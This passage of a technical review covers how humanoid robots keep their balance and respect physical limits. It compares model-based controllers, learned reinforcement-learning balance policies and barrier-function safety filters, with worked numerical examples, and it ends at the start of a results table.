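The program solves for a single instant, but whether the robot can respect a position limit depends on what it can still do later. Suppose a joint turns at 3 rad/s towards its end stop, and its motor can slow it by at most 100 rad/s². The joint needs v²/2a = 0.045 radian to stop. A controller that runs every millisecond and checks only whether the next step stays within range reacts when the joint is 0.003 radian from the end stop. Braking within that distance would take 1,500 rad/s², fifteen times what the motor can deliver. The controller can no longer satisfy both the position limit and the torque limit, although the robot satisfied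 both at every earlier step.

Designers can make the controller look several steps ahead for this one limit, or lower the permitted speed as the joint approaches the stop. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* reports that methods that handle position and acceleration limits together can rule out the conflict only if the available acceleration is constant, which it is not in practice. The survey calls enforcing position limits at a single instant "precarious".

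The robot can lose its balance in the same way. Suppose the 70 kg robot stands with its toes 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass, and a push sets it moving forward at 0.56 m/s. Its capture point is now 0.17 m ahead, 2 cm beyond the toes. The controller moves the centre of pressure to the toes, which satisfies every constraint and slows the robot at 1.6 m/s² at first. After half a second, the centre of mass has moved forward 0.171 m, past the toes, and is still moving at 0.27 m/s. Any force the floor can supply now speeds it up. A requirement that the robot slow down had many solutions at the moment of the push and now has none. Only a step could have prevented the fall, but the program considers a single instant, so nothing in it triggered one.

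### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) extends the calculation over a future horizon, often using a simpler model. If y_k is the robot's predicted state at step k and u_k the command, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(y_k,u_k)+L(y_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_{k+1}=F(y_k,u_k),\quad g(y_k,u_k)\le 0$$

Here F predicts the next state, g contains the limits, ℓ is the cost of each time step and L is the cost of the final state. The controller carries out only the beginning of the plan, then measures the state again and solves the problem from there. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes such a controller for its humanoid Atlas. The controller predicts how the state will develop over a short period and searches over actions now and in the near future. In the push example, a half-second horizon includes the moment when the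 centre of mass passes the toes, so the controller can plan a step while there is still time.

Planning for all the joints takes longer than solving for one instant. Many systems therefore plan the centre of mass and the contact forces with a simplified model, such as the inverted pendulum, and use a fast QP to compute the joint torques. The simplified model leaves out joint and torque limits, so the robot may be unable to carry out a plan that looks feasible. Choosing the order of footsteps together with the motion makes the problem much harder, and the survey describes fixing the sequence in advance as the most practical near-term option.

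The controller also plans only up to a horizon, and the robot could be unable to avoid a fall just beyond it. A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution at one time step guarantees one at the next. A common approach is to require the plan to end in a state from which the robot can stop, for example with a condition on the capture point. *MPC for Humanoid Gait Generation* (2019) shows that this condition alone does not guarantee stability. It presents a scheme that is recursively feasible under certain assumptions, proves that the walking motion then stays stable, and demonstrates the scheme in simulation on the humanoid HRP-4. Such a proof applies to the modelled robot, and an unexpected push can invalidate its guarantee unless the limits include a margin for disturbances.

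### Atlas with a large behaviour model

In August 2025, Toyota (2025) announced that Atlas had carried out a long sequence of tasks under the control of a large behaviour model, a single policy that learns many tasks from demonstrations and takes instructions in words. The Toyota Research Institute and Boston Dynamics jointly developed the model. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a network with 450 million parameters that takes in camera images, the robot's own posture and an instruction. It outputs a neck angle, joint positions for the grippers, and target poses for the torso, hands and feet.

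Boston Dynamics does not state outright which controller turns these poses into joint commands, but its account implies that the company's model predictive controller (MPC) does this for the arms, legs and torso. The neural network uses the same control interface as the system through which people steer Atlas to record demonstrations, and that system is built on the MPC. The company says that, in the steering system, the MPC allows precise manipulation while maintaining balance and avoiding collisions between parts of the robot.

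The policy also needs such a controller beneath it because of the time between its predictions. The network predicts 48 actions covering 1.6 seconds each time it runs, and the robot generally carries out the first 24, which take 0.8 seconds, before the network runs again. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m high, the gap between the capture point and a fixed centre of pressure grows about fourteenfold in that time. If someone bumps into Atlas just after a prediction, the controller has to keep it upright.

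The MPC also has to handle motions that run faster than they were demonstrated. Boston Dynamics found that it could run the policies 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the demonstrations without much effect on performance. Doubling the speed along the same path quadruples the accelerations, so a motion that was well within the contact limits during recording may exceed them when sped up.

The policy has more influence over balance than one that moves only the hands, because it also outputs foot poses. During demonstrations, the operator's feet determine Atlas's stance, its support polygon and when it intends to step. The policy acts through the same interface, so it can affect where the contacts are as well as how the body moves above them. A badly chosen stance can leave the MPC with a smaller margin even before the robot is pushed. The company's account supports the claim that a balance controller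 limits the policy, but it does not show how tightly, because it does not list the controller's constraints or explain what the controller does when they conflict.

Atlas does not always use this arrangement. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes how a newer Atlas lifts a fridge using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a learned replacement for model-based control. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) reports that an experiment with wheels combined model-based motor control with whole-body reinforcement learning.

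### Wrong numbers and missing contacts

The program computes its solution from a model of the robot, which never quite matches the real robot. Lee and colleagues' model put TOCABI's mass at 96 kg, but the robot weighed 102 kg.

Sovukluk and colleagues measured the effect of such an error on Kangaroo, a 41 kg biped, by having it squat up and down by 20 cm. At the top of the movement, the centre of mass was 1.6 cm too low. When they added 5 kg without telling the controller, the error grew to 2.4 cm. For a constant unmodelled force F, the controller they tested settles with an error of

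$$e = \frac{F}{m K_p}$$

which gives a force of about 147 N with the extra load, against roughly 100 N without it. The difference matches the added weight, and the rest comes from friction and other modelling errors. A slightly low squat is harmless, unlike the error in the capture point that an unmodelled load held out in front would cause.

Damage can make the model wrong in more serious ways. *First do not fall* (2022) studies a damaged humanoid that uses a wall for support. The controller's model is left unchanged after the damage because the extent of the damage is unknown, so the program keeps assigning work to a joint that may no longer be able to do it.

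The robot can slip if the friction value is set too high. When the 70 kg robot stands with its full weight on the floor and μ is set to 0.6, the program allows it to push forwards or backwards with up to 291 N. If the floor is wet and the true value is 0.2, the feet slide at 137 N. A designer can enter a lower value, but the robot will also move more cautiously on floors with good grip. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may still lose its balance if friction or the height of the ground is uncertain.

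Contact errors have more abrupt effects. The controller treats the list of feet touching the floor as fixed during each control step. If the list includes a foot that hangs a centimetre above a dip in the floor, the controller may assign half the robot's weight to it, about 340 N for the 70 kg robot. With nothing to push against, the leg shoots downwards, and the body begins to drop towards that side until the foot lands or the software corrects the list. The correction can also make the torques jump, because it changes the constraints from one control step to the next.

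Kangaroo had this kind of trouble in jumps of only 1.3 and 3 cm. The force readings from its two legs differed by 70 N, and the left foot bounced and lost contact on landing. Both controllers in the comparison had difficulty steadying that leg. One of them needed extra damping when a foot that should have been still was moving.

### When the program has no solution

Sometimes the constraints contradict each other and the solver returns no command. New constraints are a typical cause. According to *Impact-Aware Task-Space Quadratic-Programming Control* (2020), switching to stricter limits during a motion can leave the solver without a solution, because the robot may already be moving too fast to meet them. HRP-4, for example, may be unable to slow down enough within one 5 ms control step. Switching back to looser limits does not cause this problem. A safety function that tightens the limits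 when a person approaches would have to tighten them gradually, or early enough for the robot to comply.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra unknown δ that measures how far the solution may break a limit. The constraint and the cost become

$$A\ddot q \ge b - \delta,\qquad \delta\ge 0,\qquad \text{cost} + \rho\,\delta^2$$

A large penalty ρ keeps δ close to zero whenever the program can satisfy the original limit. If every conflicting limit has a slack variable, a solution always exists. Slack variables add little computing time. In quadruped tests reported in *On Terrain-Aware Locomotion for Legged Robots* (2022), they raised the solution time from 90–110 to 120–150 microseconds.

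How a robot behaves at its limits depends on which of them the designer softens. *A Whole-Body Controller Based on a Simplified Template for Rendering Impedances* (2022) softens only the motion of the swinging legs and keeps the equations of motion, friction, standing contacts, torque limits and joint limits hard. *Passive Whole-body Control for Quadruped Robots* (2018) shows that, with this choice, a hip joint that reaches its limit stays within range while the foot strays from its path. Softening the friction limit would achieve little, because the program would find a solution that needs more friction than the floor can provide, and the foot would slip.

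Slack lets the controller violate a limit at a large penalty, even when that limit protects a person, such as a minimum distance between the robot's hand and a face. Lee and colleagues did not need slack on TOCABI because its upper body has enough joints to satisfy their limits in more than one way. They note that slack often gives a practical solution on robots with fewer joints but may remove the safety guarantee.

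The slack value is also an unreliable measure of the actual violation. *Behavior--Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) reports simulations with a very high penalty, in which the program used slack in 110 solutions under one control mode and 186 under another. The largest position slack was 0.077 mm, while the simulated robot crossed its limit by about 0.1 mm. These distances are tiny, but the cause of the discrepancy is general. Slack measures the violation the program predicts from its simplified model, and the robot's real motion differs from that prediction. A monitor that reads only the slack can therefore miss part of the violation, so it needs a separate measurement of the robot's actual position.

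## Balance controllers that are themselves learned

On many current humanoids, the controller that keeps the robot upright is itself a neural network. Unlike a model-based controller, it has no built-in contact limits that apply regardless of what the task policy requests. Engineers mostly learn how it responds to a request by testing it in simulation or on the robot.

A learned controller may also have the same gaps in its training data as the layer above it. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a tracking policy developed at NVIDIA and a motion planner that supplies its reference motions. They trained both on the same collection of human movements, so a motion missing from that collection is new to both.

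### How training works

Luo and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots on each of 128 graphics processors for seven days. The software updated the network 50,000 times, each time after every robot had moved for 24 control steps, about half a second. This adds up to roughly 400 years of simulated movement.

The training algorithm adjusts two networks. The policy chooses joint targets with some random variation, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. If a variation brings more reward than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes it slightly more likely. Developers need the critic only during training, so it can use information that the real robot lacks, such as the body's exact speed. The policy learns to maximise the expected total

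$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With SONIC's γ of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts 61%, and one ten seconds ahead counts less than 1%.

For a tracking policy, most of the reward comes from following the reference. Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST2*, use

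$$r = e^{-\alpha\lVert p_{\text{cmd}}-p_{\text{cur}}\rVert} + r_{\text{reg}}$$

where p_cmd is the commanded motion and p_cur the actual one. The first term is 1 for perfect tracking and approaches 0 as the error grows, and α sets how fast. The second term contains penalties, for example for abrupt changes in the output.

A robot lying on the floor tracks a walking motion badly, so this reward already favours staying upright. Developers usually strengthen the effect by ending the episode when the robot falls. For the humanoid Digit, *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) used 16-second episodes that ended early if the robot fell. The policy then loses all the reward it could still have earned. If each step earns one point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, that loss is up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

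### Random pushes and varied physics

A policy trained in one simulation can come to depend on details that are wrong for the real robot. Developers therefore give each simulated robot different physics, so that only behaviour that works across the whole range earns a high reward. This technique is called domain randomisation. Luo and colleagues varied the static friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6 and moved the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 7.5 cm forwards or backwards and 10 cm sideways. They simulated pushes by suddenly changing the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction.

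Developers can also vary the robot's total mass and the delay between a measurement and the motor's response, although SONIC's published ranges include neither. The later a robot reacts, the smaller the push it can withstand, and a policy trained only with instant responses may correct too late.

The robot cannot directly measure most of these quantities, so SONIC's policy receives the last ten steps of joint readings and its own past outputs. If a leg has moved less than expected from its commands, the cause may be a heavy load or a slipping foot, and the policy can learn to respond to that pattern.

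Randomisation helps only with the differences that developers think to vary. In *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab*, Velagapudi (2024), chief technology officer of Digit's maker, describes early policies that walked well in simulation but slid around wildly on the real robot. The simulator miscalculated the impact of Digit's toes, partly because it simplified their shape and inaccurately modelled how energy passed through the drives. The company spent six months tracking down the causes. It could have added a reward against sliding, but Velagapudi warns that such patches make a policy unpredictable when combined with new rewards. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility also runs its policies in a second simulator with different contact physics, which exposes errors that don't show up in the first.

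### Why learned controllers can recover from more pushes

A quadratic program solved for a single instant does not account for what happens later, but training does, through the rewards that follow each action. A simulated robot that steps early keeps collecting reward, while one that waits falls half a second later, so training makes early stepping more likely without anyone writing a rule for it.

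Model-based controllers also depend on assumptions about contact. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that they commonly rely on the feet staying in place while the hands work, which keeps the calculation manageable but stops the robot from stepping when someone bumps into it. Velagapudi adds that when Digit loses its footing, it may be unable to tell whether something is pushing it, it is caught on an object, or its feet are slipping. A model-based controller needs a model of the right situation, while a learned one can use a response that worked reasonably well in all three.

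Classical push recovery often relies on hand-written rules for switching between controllers, as Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning*. They instead trained a single policy that covered several strategies on a simulated iCub humanoid. The simulated robot in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* used its ankles against pushes of 50 to 100 N, its hips against those up to 200 N, and a step against those up to 300 N. It braced itself with its hands against stronger pushes.

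Van Marum and colleagues made one of the few repeatable comparisons of balance controllers on a real humanoid, testing the manufacturer's model-based controller and several learned ones on Digit. They pulled on the standing robot with a weight attached by a rope, which applied 79 to 214 N and disconnected automatically after 200 to 500 ms.

The researchers first trained a controller with pushes of 200 to 800 N, but these lasted only 20 ms and so delivered at most 16 newton-seconds. The pulls in the test delivered between 16 and 107 newton-seconds. The controller failed against the strongest backward pull, and it withstood some sideways pulls but fell under weaker ones. The researchers then retrained it with the same reward and with pushes of 20 to 200 N lasting 200 to 500 ms. The retrained controller outperformed the manufacturer's and passed every test, including an extra half-second pull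 of 258 N, the most the test device could deliver. However, they tested each combination of force and duration at most five times, and a controller that falls 13% of the time would pass five trials in a row about half the time.

How much learning improves balance depends heavily on which controllers are compared. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) pushed a simulated four-legged robot in six directions at ten strengths. The robot survived 50% of the trials with a model-based controller, 54% with a learned policy that commanded the joints directly, and 77% with a learned policy that adjusted the inputs of a model-based controller. The researchers caution that the joint-level policy followed a general training recipe and could do better if trained for this test. Model-based controllers can also improve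 a great deal. In *Bracing for Impact* (2025), a new model-based controller that could use nearby walls recovered in 70.6% of 1,440 simulated cases, compared with 16.8% for a simpler one.

### TWIST2, SONIC, Digit and Helix 02

Like the other three systems, Figure's Helix 02 has a learned balance controller. This controller, called System 0, is the lowest layer of Helix 02, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

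| System | Network size | Training | Control rate | Published balance results on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 | Not given | About 20,000 motion clips | 50 Hz | Task results only, no push tests |
| SONIC | 42 million parameters | 611 hours of human motion, 128 processors for seven days | 50 Hz | 123 of 124 motions completed; stayed up when an 11 kg object fell on it |
| Digit's whole-body controller | Under 1 million parameters | Decades of simulated time in three or four days | Not given | No fall or push figures |
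| Helix 02, System 0 | 10 million parameters | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, more than 200,000 parallel simulations | 1,000 Hz | No fall or push figures |

TWIST2 lets a person steer a Unitree G1 humanoid through a virtual-reality headset and record demonstrations. An expert recorded 98 two-handed pick-and-place demonstrations in 18.5 minutes without a failure. When a task policy replaced the operator, the robot kicked a box to its target in six of seven trials, stepping forward after each kick to keep its balance. These results show that the tracker can handle ordinary tasks, but they do not measure how hard a push it can withstand. Ze and colleagues report that the tracker struggles with very dynamic movements such as sprinting.

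SONIC has the most extensive measurements. In simulation, it followed 98.5% of 7,016 motions of kinds absent from its training data. An attempt failed if the height of the trunk, a hand or a foot differed from the reference by more than 25 cm. On a real G1, Luo and colleagues tried 124 motions once each. The average position error of the feet rose from 29 mm in simulation to 54 mm on the robot, while the error of the upper body barely changed. The simulation was therefore least accurate at the robot's feet, which support it.

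Agility released Digit's controller in August 2025, according to Humanoid.Guide's *Agility Whole-Body Control FM*. The network was trained to reach hand positions drawn at random from the whole workspace rather than to imitate recorded human motion, which contains few of the extreme reaches that shift the centre of mass most. Agility reports that the controller transferred to the real robot without further training. Van Marum and colleagues also ran their push tests on Digit, but with different networks, so their success rates do not apply to this controller.

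In Figure's four-minute demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts.

### Is a learned balance controller a safety layer?

Agility calls its controller an "always on" safety layer. The argument is that an engineer who writes recovery routines has to foresee each disturbance, whereas a policy trained on huge numbers of random disturbances can also handle ones nobody listed. The policy does this during every task, whatever the layer above it requests.

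There is evidence that learned controllers can withstand disturbances that differ from those in their training data. SONIC's training pushes were sudden changes in speed, yet the real robot kept its balance when an 11 kg object fell on it from above head height. In *Workhorse* (2026), a G1 stayed on its feet when a person pushed and kicked it as it moved boxes, although none of the human demonstrations contained a push. The policies in *HANDOFF* (2026) trained with speed changes of up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and stayed upright under changes four times as large. The retrained Digit controller is stronger evidence than the SONIC and *Workhorse* demonstrations, because a machine applied measured forces and the researchers counted the falls.

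Critics reply that a penalty in the reward discourages a behaviour without preventing it. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) write that a policy trained this way "is rewarded for being smooth, but it is not prevented" from exceeding limits on speed or acceleration. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) similarly argues that reinforcement learning cannot rule out falls or violations of physical limits, either during or after training.

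SONIC's reward gives the policy 7 points per step for perfect tracking. It subtracts 0.1 points for each body part, other than the wrists and ankles, that touches something with more than 1 N of force, so a light touch above that threshold gets the same penalty as a hard blow. If pressing an elbow against a table reduced the typical position error of the head, wrists and ankles from 5 to 4.3 cm, the gain in tracking reward would roughly cancel the contact penalty. The reward subtracts 10 points for a joint beyond its limit, more than perfect tracking earns in that step, but a brief violation still increases the total reward if it prevents a fall that would lose far more points.

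Training deducts points from the controller's reward when the robot falls. If the deduction is 100 points, a movement that raises the chance of a fall by one percentage point lowers the reward by one point on average. Training favours that movement whenever it adds more than one point to the rest of the reward.

Critics also have evidence from conditions outside training. In *ADAPT* (2026), a 4 kg load in one hand, outside the training range, pulled a baseline policy visibly off balance. *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) compared several policies on a real robot. The policies withstood pushes and pulls on the torso about equally well but differed widely when the force acted on the hands. A policy that withstands one kind of push may therefore not withstand another. Policies can violate even limits that developers know during training. For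 example, TWIST2 let the robot's arms collide while following a collision-free reference.

With its first learned controller, Digit fell under weaker pulls after withstanding stronger ones, so the tests it passed did not establish a safe range of forces. In the pendulum model, by contrast, a robot that can withstand a push can also withstand any weaker push in the same direction, so one test at the limit covers all the weaker pushes.

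Both sides can be right. Learned controllers prevent many falls, including some that model-based ones do not, and a robot that falls less often is safer. But functional safety requires a known failure rate, and none of these tests provides one. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety among SONIC's limitations and say it may lose its balance in extreme conditions. Agility Robotics does not rely on balance alone. In Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, co-founder Jonathan Hurst says robots like Digit could fall, and the article describes a barrier that separates Digit from workers for this reason.

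### Putting constraints into training

Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to turn some of these preferences into limits. Panchal and colleagues set maximums for each joint's speed, acceleration and torque, and for how fast its command may change. The speed limit is higher for leg joints (10 rad/s) than for arm joints (1.5 rad/s) because the legs have to react quickly.

During training, the method assigns each step a probability of ending the episode. Let ĉ be a measured value divided by its limit. Between 70% and 100% of the limit, the probability is

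$$\delta = p_{\max}\big[1-(1-u)^2\big],\qquad u=\frac{\hat c-0.7}{0.3}$$

and beyond the limit it rises further, up to 1. For the arms, p_max is 0.5. An arm joint at 85% of its speed limit therefore has a δ of about 0.38, which removes 38% of the reward the policy can expect from then on. On a real G1, this policy changed its arm commands 2.5 times more gently than one trained with smoothness rewards, and its arm accelerations were 2.2 times lower. The limits also have physical units, so engineers can set them from measurements instead of balancing them against other rewards.

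Training still maximises an average, and nothing in the finished network blocks an arm speed of 1.6 rad/s. Control barrier functions do not block it either if developers use them only during training.

Another option is to keep a quadratic program below the learned policy, as Banuş and colleagues did in their best-performing design. Their policy chooses desired forces, footholds and step timing 100 times a second, and the program applies the friction and contact limits 500 times a second. Footholds accounted for most of the benefit that the researchers could trace to a single input. Survival fell from 77% to 67% when the policy could not control them. This design restores constraints that engineers can inspect, but it does not guarantee balance, because the quadratic program considers only a single instant.

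## Safety filters that correct a learned policy's commands

A safety filter checks each command from a learned policy against a written condition. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that meets it. Engineers can therefore add a rule such as "keep the hand above this table" after training, without changing the network. Whether the robot's motion satisfies the rule depends on how strong its motors are and how accurate the filter's model is.

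### Safe sets and barrier functions

The designer first chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive in acceptable states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a hand above a table, h can simply be the distance between the two. The safe set S contains every acceptable state:

$$S=\{x : h(x)\ge 0\}$$

This set is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. The designer can achieve this by limiting how fast h may fall:

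$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here u is the command and α is a positive number called the gain. The robot may approach the limit quickly while it is far away and h is large, but at the limit h is zero and cannot decrease further. In the worst case h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it.

The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. Lee and colleagues give a more general definition, in which any function of h that is zero at h = 0 and increases from there can replace αh.

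The filter then solves a small quadratic program at each control step:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Suppose a hand is 0.2 m above a table, the gain is 5 per second, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s sideways and 1.6 m/s downwards. The inequality limits the downward speed to 5 × 0.2 = 1 m/s, so the filter reduces the downward command to that limit and leaves the sideways command unchanged.

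Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this combination with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. An older technique, the artificial potential field, pushes the robot away from obstacles with a force that rises steeply near the boundary. Lee and colleagues note that this force can make the robot oscillate near the boundary, while a barrier function changes a command only when necessary.

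### A hand that obeys the formula and still hits the table

The speed limit in the example assumes that the hand can change speed instantly, but a real arm needs time to brake. If the arm can slow the hand by at most 6 m/s², a hand moving at 1 m/s can stop in v²/2a, or about 0.08 m, well short of the table.

With a gain of 10 per second, the same formula allows the hand to move at 2 m/s when it is 0.2 m from the table. The hand needs 0.33 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the table at about 1.3 m/s even under full braking, although its speed stayed within the formula's limit until braking began.

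The cause is the required deceleration. A hand that follows the limit v = αd, where d is its distance from the table, must decelerate at α²d. At 0.2 m this is 5 m/s² for the lower gain and 20 m/s² for the higher one. The arm can decelerate at 5 m/s² but not at 20 m/s², so with the higher gain the program soon has no solution that the motors can carry out. For this arm, distance with a gain of 10 is therefore not a true barrier function over the full range of speeds.

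A lower top speed would also solve the problem. The arm can follow the formula all the way to the table if the hand never exceeds 0.6 m/s with a gain of 10, or 1.2 m/s with a gain of 5. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which higher gains restrict the robot less but make the filter more short-sighted.

Designers can instead include the braking distance in the barrier function:

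$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

At 0.2 m and 2 m/s, this h is −0.13 m, so the state is already outside the safe set. The fastest acceptable approach at that distance is 1.55 m/s. On a humanoid, a_max is hard to determine because the braking an arm can achieve depends on its posture, its load and what the feet can support.

Conflicts between safety conditions and motor limits are a general problem with these programs. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive ways to check in advance where a solution will always exist. Their results apply to systems with linear equations of motion, but a humanoid's are strongly nonlinear.

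A filter that acts on torques also needs a modified inequality. A torque changes the hand's acceleration, so it does not appear in the formula for the rate at which the distance shrinks. The usual remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice:

$$h_2=\dot h+\alpha h,\qquad \dot h_2\ge-\alpha_2 h_2$$

For the hand, this limits the acceleration towards the table to

$$\dot v\le \alpha\alpha_2 d-(\alpha+\alpha_2)v$$

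With both gains at 5, a hand 0.2 m away and moving at 1 m/s must brake at 5 m/s² or more. At the same distance and 0.5 m/s, it may keep its speed but not accelerate.

### ConstrainedMimic

Morton and colleagues built ConstrainedMimic, a set of filters for the input and output of an existing tracking policy. At the input, they correct the reference motion, either while converting a person's movements to the robot's proportions or afterwards, on a motion that already fits the robot. The command at this level is a set of joint speeds.

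Another filter acts on the policy's output. It uses the PD law to calculate the torques that the policy's joint targets would produce, corrects those torques, and converts the result back into joint targets, which suit the control interface of the Unitree G1. The policy needs no retraining.

Three kinds of barrier function cover the robot's limits:

$$h_{\text{joint}}=\begin{bmatrix} q-q_{\min}\\ q_{\max}-q\end{bmatrix},\qquad h_{\text{collision}}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert-r_i-r_j,\qquad h_{\text{CoM}}=b-A\,x_{\text{CoM}}$$

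The joint function gives the distance of each joint from its end stops. For collisions, the software covers the robot with spheres, and h is the gap between two spheres with centres x_i and x_j and radii r_i and r_j. Similar formulas apply to flat surfaces and cylinders. The last function gives the distance from the centre of mass, projected onto the floor, to each edge of the support polygon, which A and b describe.

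The centre-of-mass function looks like the static balance rule, but the barrier inequality adds speed to it. If e is the position of the polygon's front edge, limiting the forward speed to α(e − x) is the same as requiring

$$x+\frac{\dot x}{\alpha}\le e$$

When α equals the pendulum's ω, the left side is the capture point. A larger gain lets the capture point move beyond the feet. For the 70 kg robot from the earlier examples, with its toes 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass, a gain of 5 permits a forward speed of 0.75 m/s. The robot can absorb only 0.5 m/s without taking a step, so a seemingly harmless gain can allow a fall, just as it allowed the hand to hit the table.

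#### Crossed arms and a karate chop

Morton and colleagues measured each filter's effect in simulation on the two motions mentioned earlier, in which the robot's arms cross or its hand chops towards a table that the policy has no information about. They ran 100 trials for each combination of filters, varying settings such as the table height and playing the motion at between half and twice its normal speed. In each cell, the first figure is for TWIST2 and the second is for SONIC.

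| Filters in use | Arms crossed: time in violation | Arms crossed: largest violation | Chop: time in violation | Chop: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% / 37.7% | 97 / 100 mm | 20.6% / 18.9% | 424 / 253 mm |
| Reference motion only | 8.5% / 7.5% | 12 / 53 mm | 12.6% / 7.6% | 100 / 65 mm |
| Torques only | 0.35% / 1.24% | 0.50 / 0.43 mm | 0.28% / 3.10% | 0.09 / 5.98 mm |
| Both | 0.02% / 0.00% | 0.03 / 0.00 mm | 0.05% / 0.29% | 0.02 / 0.25 mm |

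Without a filter, both policies did about equally badly, although SONIC had far more training. The reference filter left sizeable violations because the policy overshot, and the torque filter removed most of them. The combination did best in every column, but even if a hundred trials contained no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The researchers repeated the chop on a real G1 with TWIST2. In simulation, the torque filter alone had kept the hand above the table while restricting the motion least. On the robot, the hand slightly crossed the limit with this filter alone when it moved fast. The filter's model did not match the robot's friction and masses exactly, and measurements and commands arrived late. With both filters on, the hand stayed within the limit more reliably. The researchers therefore recommend filtering at both levels, since the causes of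 error differ.

#### Leaning and ducking

A filter can also satisfy its condition with a motion that no robot could carry out. Morton and colleagues gave the reference filter a dance move that leans so far forward that a person needs special shoes to do it. A basic filter kept the centre of mass above the original footprint, but the corrected motion lifted the feet off the ground.

When the feet were held in place but the barrier function did not account for this, the motion violated the limits, because the filter relied on movements that were no longer possible. Including the foot contacts in the barrier condition fixed this. The filter is meant to change the command as little as possible, but when it minimised the total change in joint speeds, the robot made unwanted movements at the edge of the safe set. The final version instead gives priority to the motion of the centre of mass and of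 any hands and feet that are not in contact, followed by the overall posture.

Another weakness of the filter is that it considers only the next instant, so it cannot compare the outcomes of different movements. In simulation, a robot had to walk under a cylinder at head height, which it could do by crouching forwards or bending backwards. Both movements satisfy the collision condition at each step, but bending backwards makes the robot unstable. During teleoperation a person can choose to crouch instead, but an autonomous robot would need a planner above the filter to make that choice.

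#### Speed and soft guarantees

On a desktop computer, all the filters ran at 1,000 Hz or more, even with over 300 constraints. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot, they ran well above the policies' 50 Hz. Speed matters because the barrier theory assumes continuous correction. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm between corrections at 50 Hz and 1 mm at 1,000 Hz. Morton and colleagues warn that the slower rate can cause noticeable violations of a limit or chattering near it.

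Slack variables also weaken the guarantee, because they let the program break a limit when no command satisfies every limit. Adding torque limits to the program often works in practice, but the proof of forward invariance no longer holds.

The tests leave out several conditions that matter near people. The researchers evaluated the torque filter only with both feet known to be on flat ground, so they did not test it on a walking robot, whose contacts with the ground keep changing. They supplied the position and shape of each obstacle instead of obtaining them from the robot's cameras. The filters also do not account for pushes that could make the robot fall.

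### Filtering accelerations

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, present a filter called Acc-CBF-QP. It also acts below the policy and needs no retraining, but its program solves for joint accelerations. Limits on position, speed, torque and the distance between body parts then all become linear inequalities. For the upper limit q₊ of a joint, the inequality is

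$$\ddot q\le-\lambda\dot q+\frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}(q_+-q)$$

where λ sets how closely and quickly the joint may approach the limit, and a ζ above 1 makes the approach more cautious. With λ at 10 and ζ at 1, this is the same braking rule as the one for the hand with both gains at 5.

The filter comes in two versions. TorqueTask stays as close as possible to the torques that the policy's command would produce, while FDTask stays as close as possible to the accelerations those torques would cause. FDTask relies more heavily on the robot model, which it needs to calculate the accelerations. Model error was a serious concern on the Unitree H1 humanoid, because the mass in the manufacturer's description differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight. The researchers corrected much of this error by hand and added an observer, which is software that estimates outside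 forces and remaining model errors from the robot's motion.

The filter was tested on a walking policy whose training already included limits, using a method that can end the episode when the policy violates one. The policy ran at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz. Each filter calculation took about 0.35 ms of the 2.5 ms available.

| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | With TorqueTask | With FDTask |
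|---|---|---|---|
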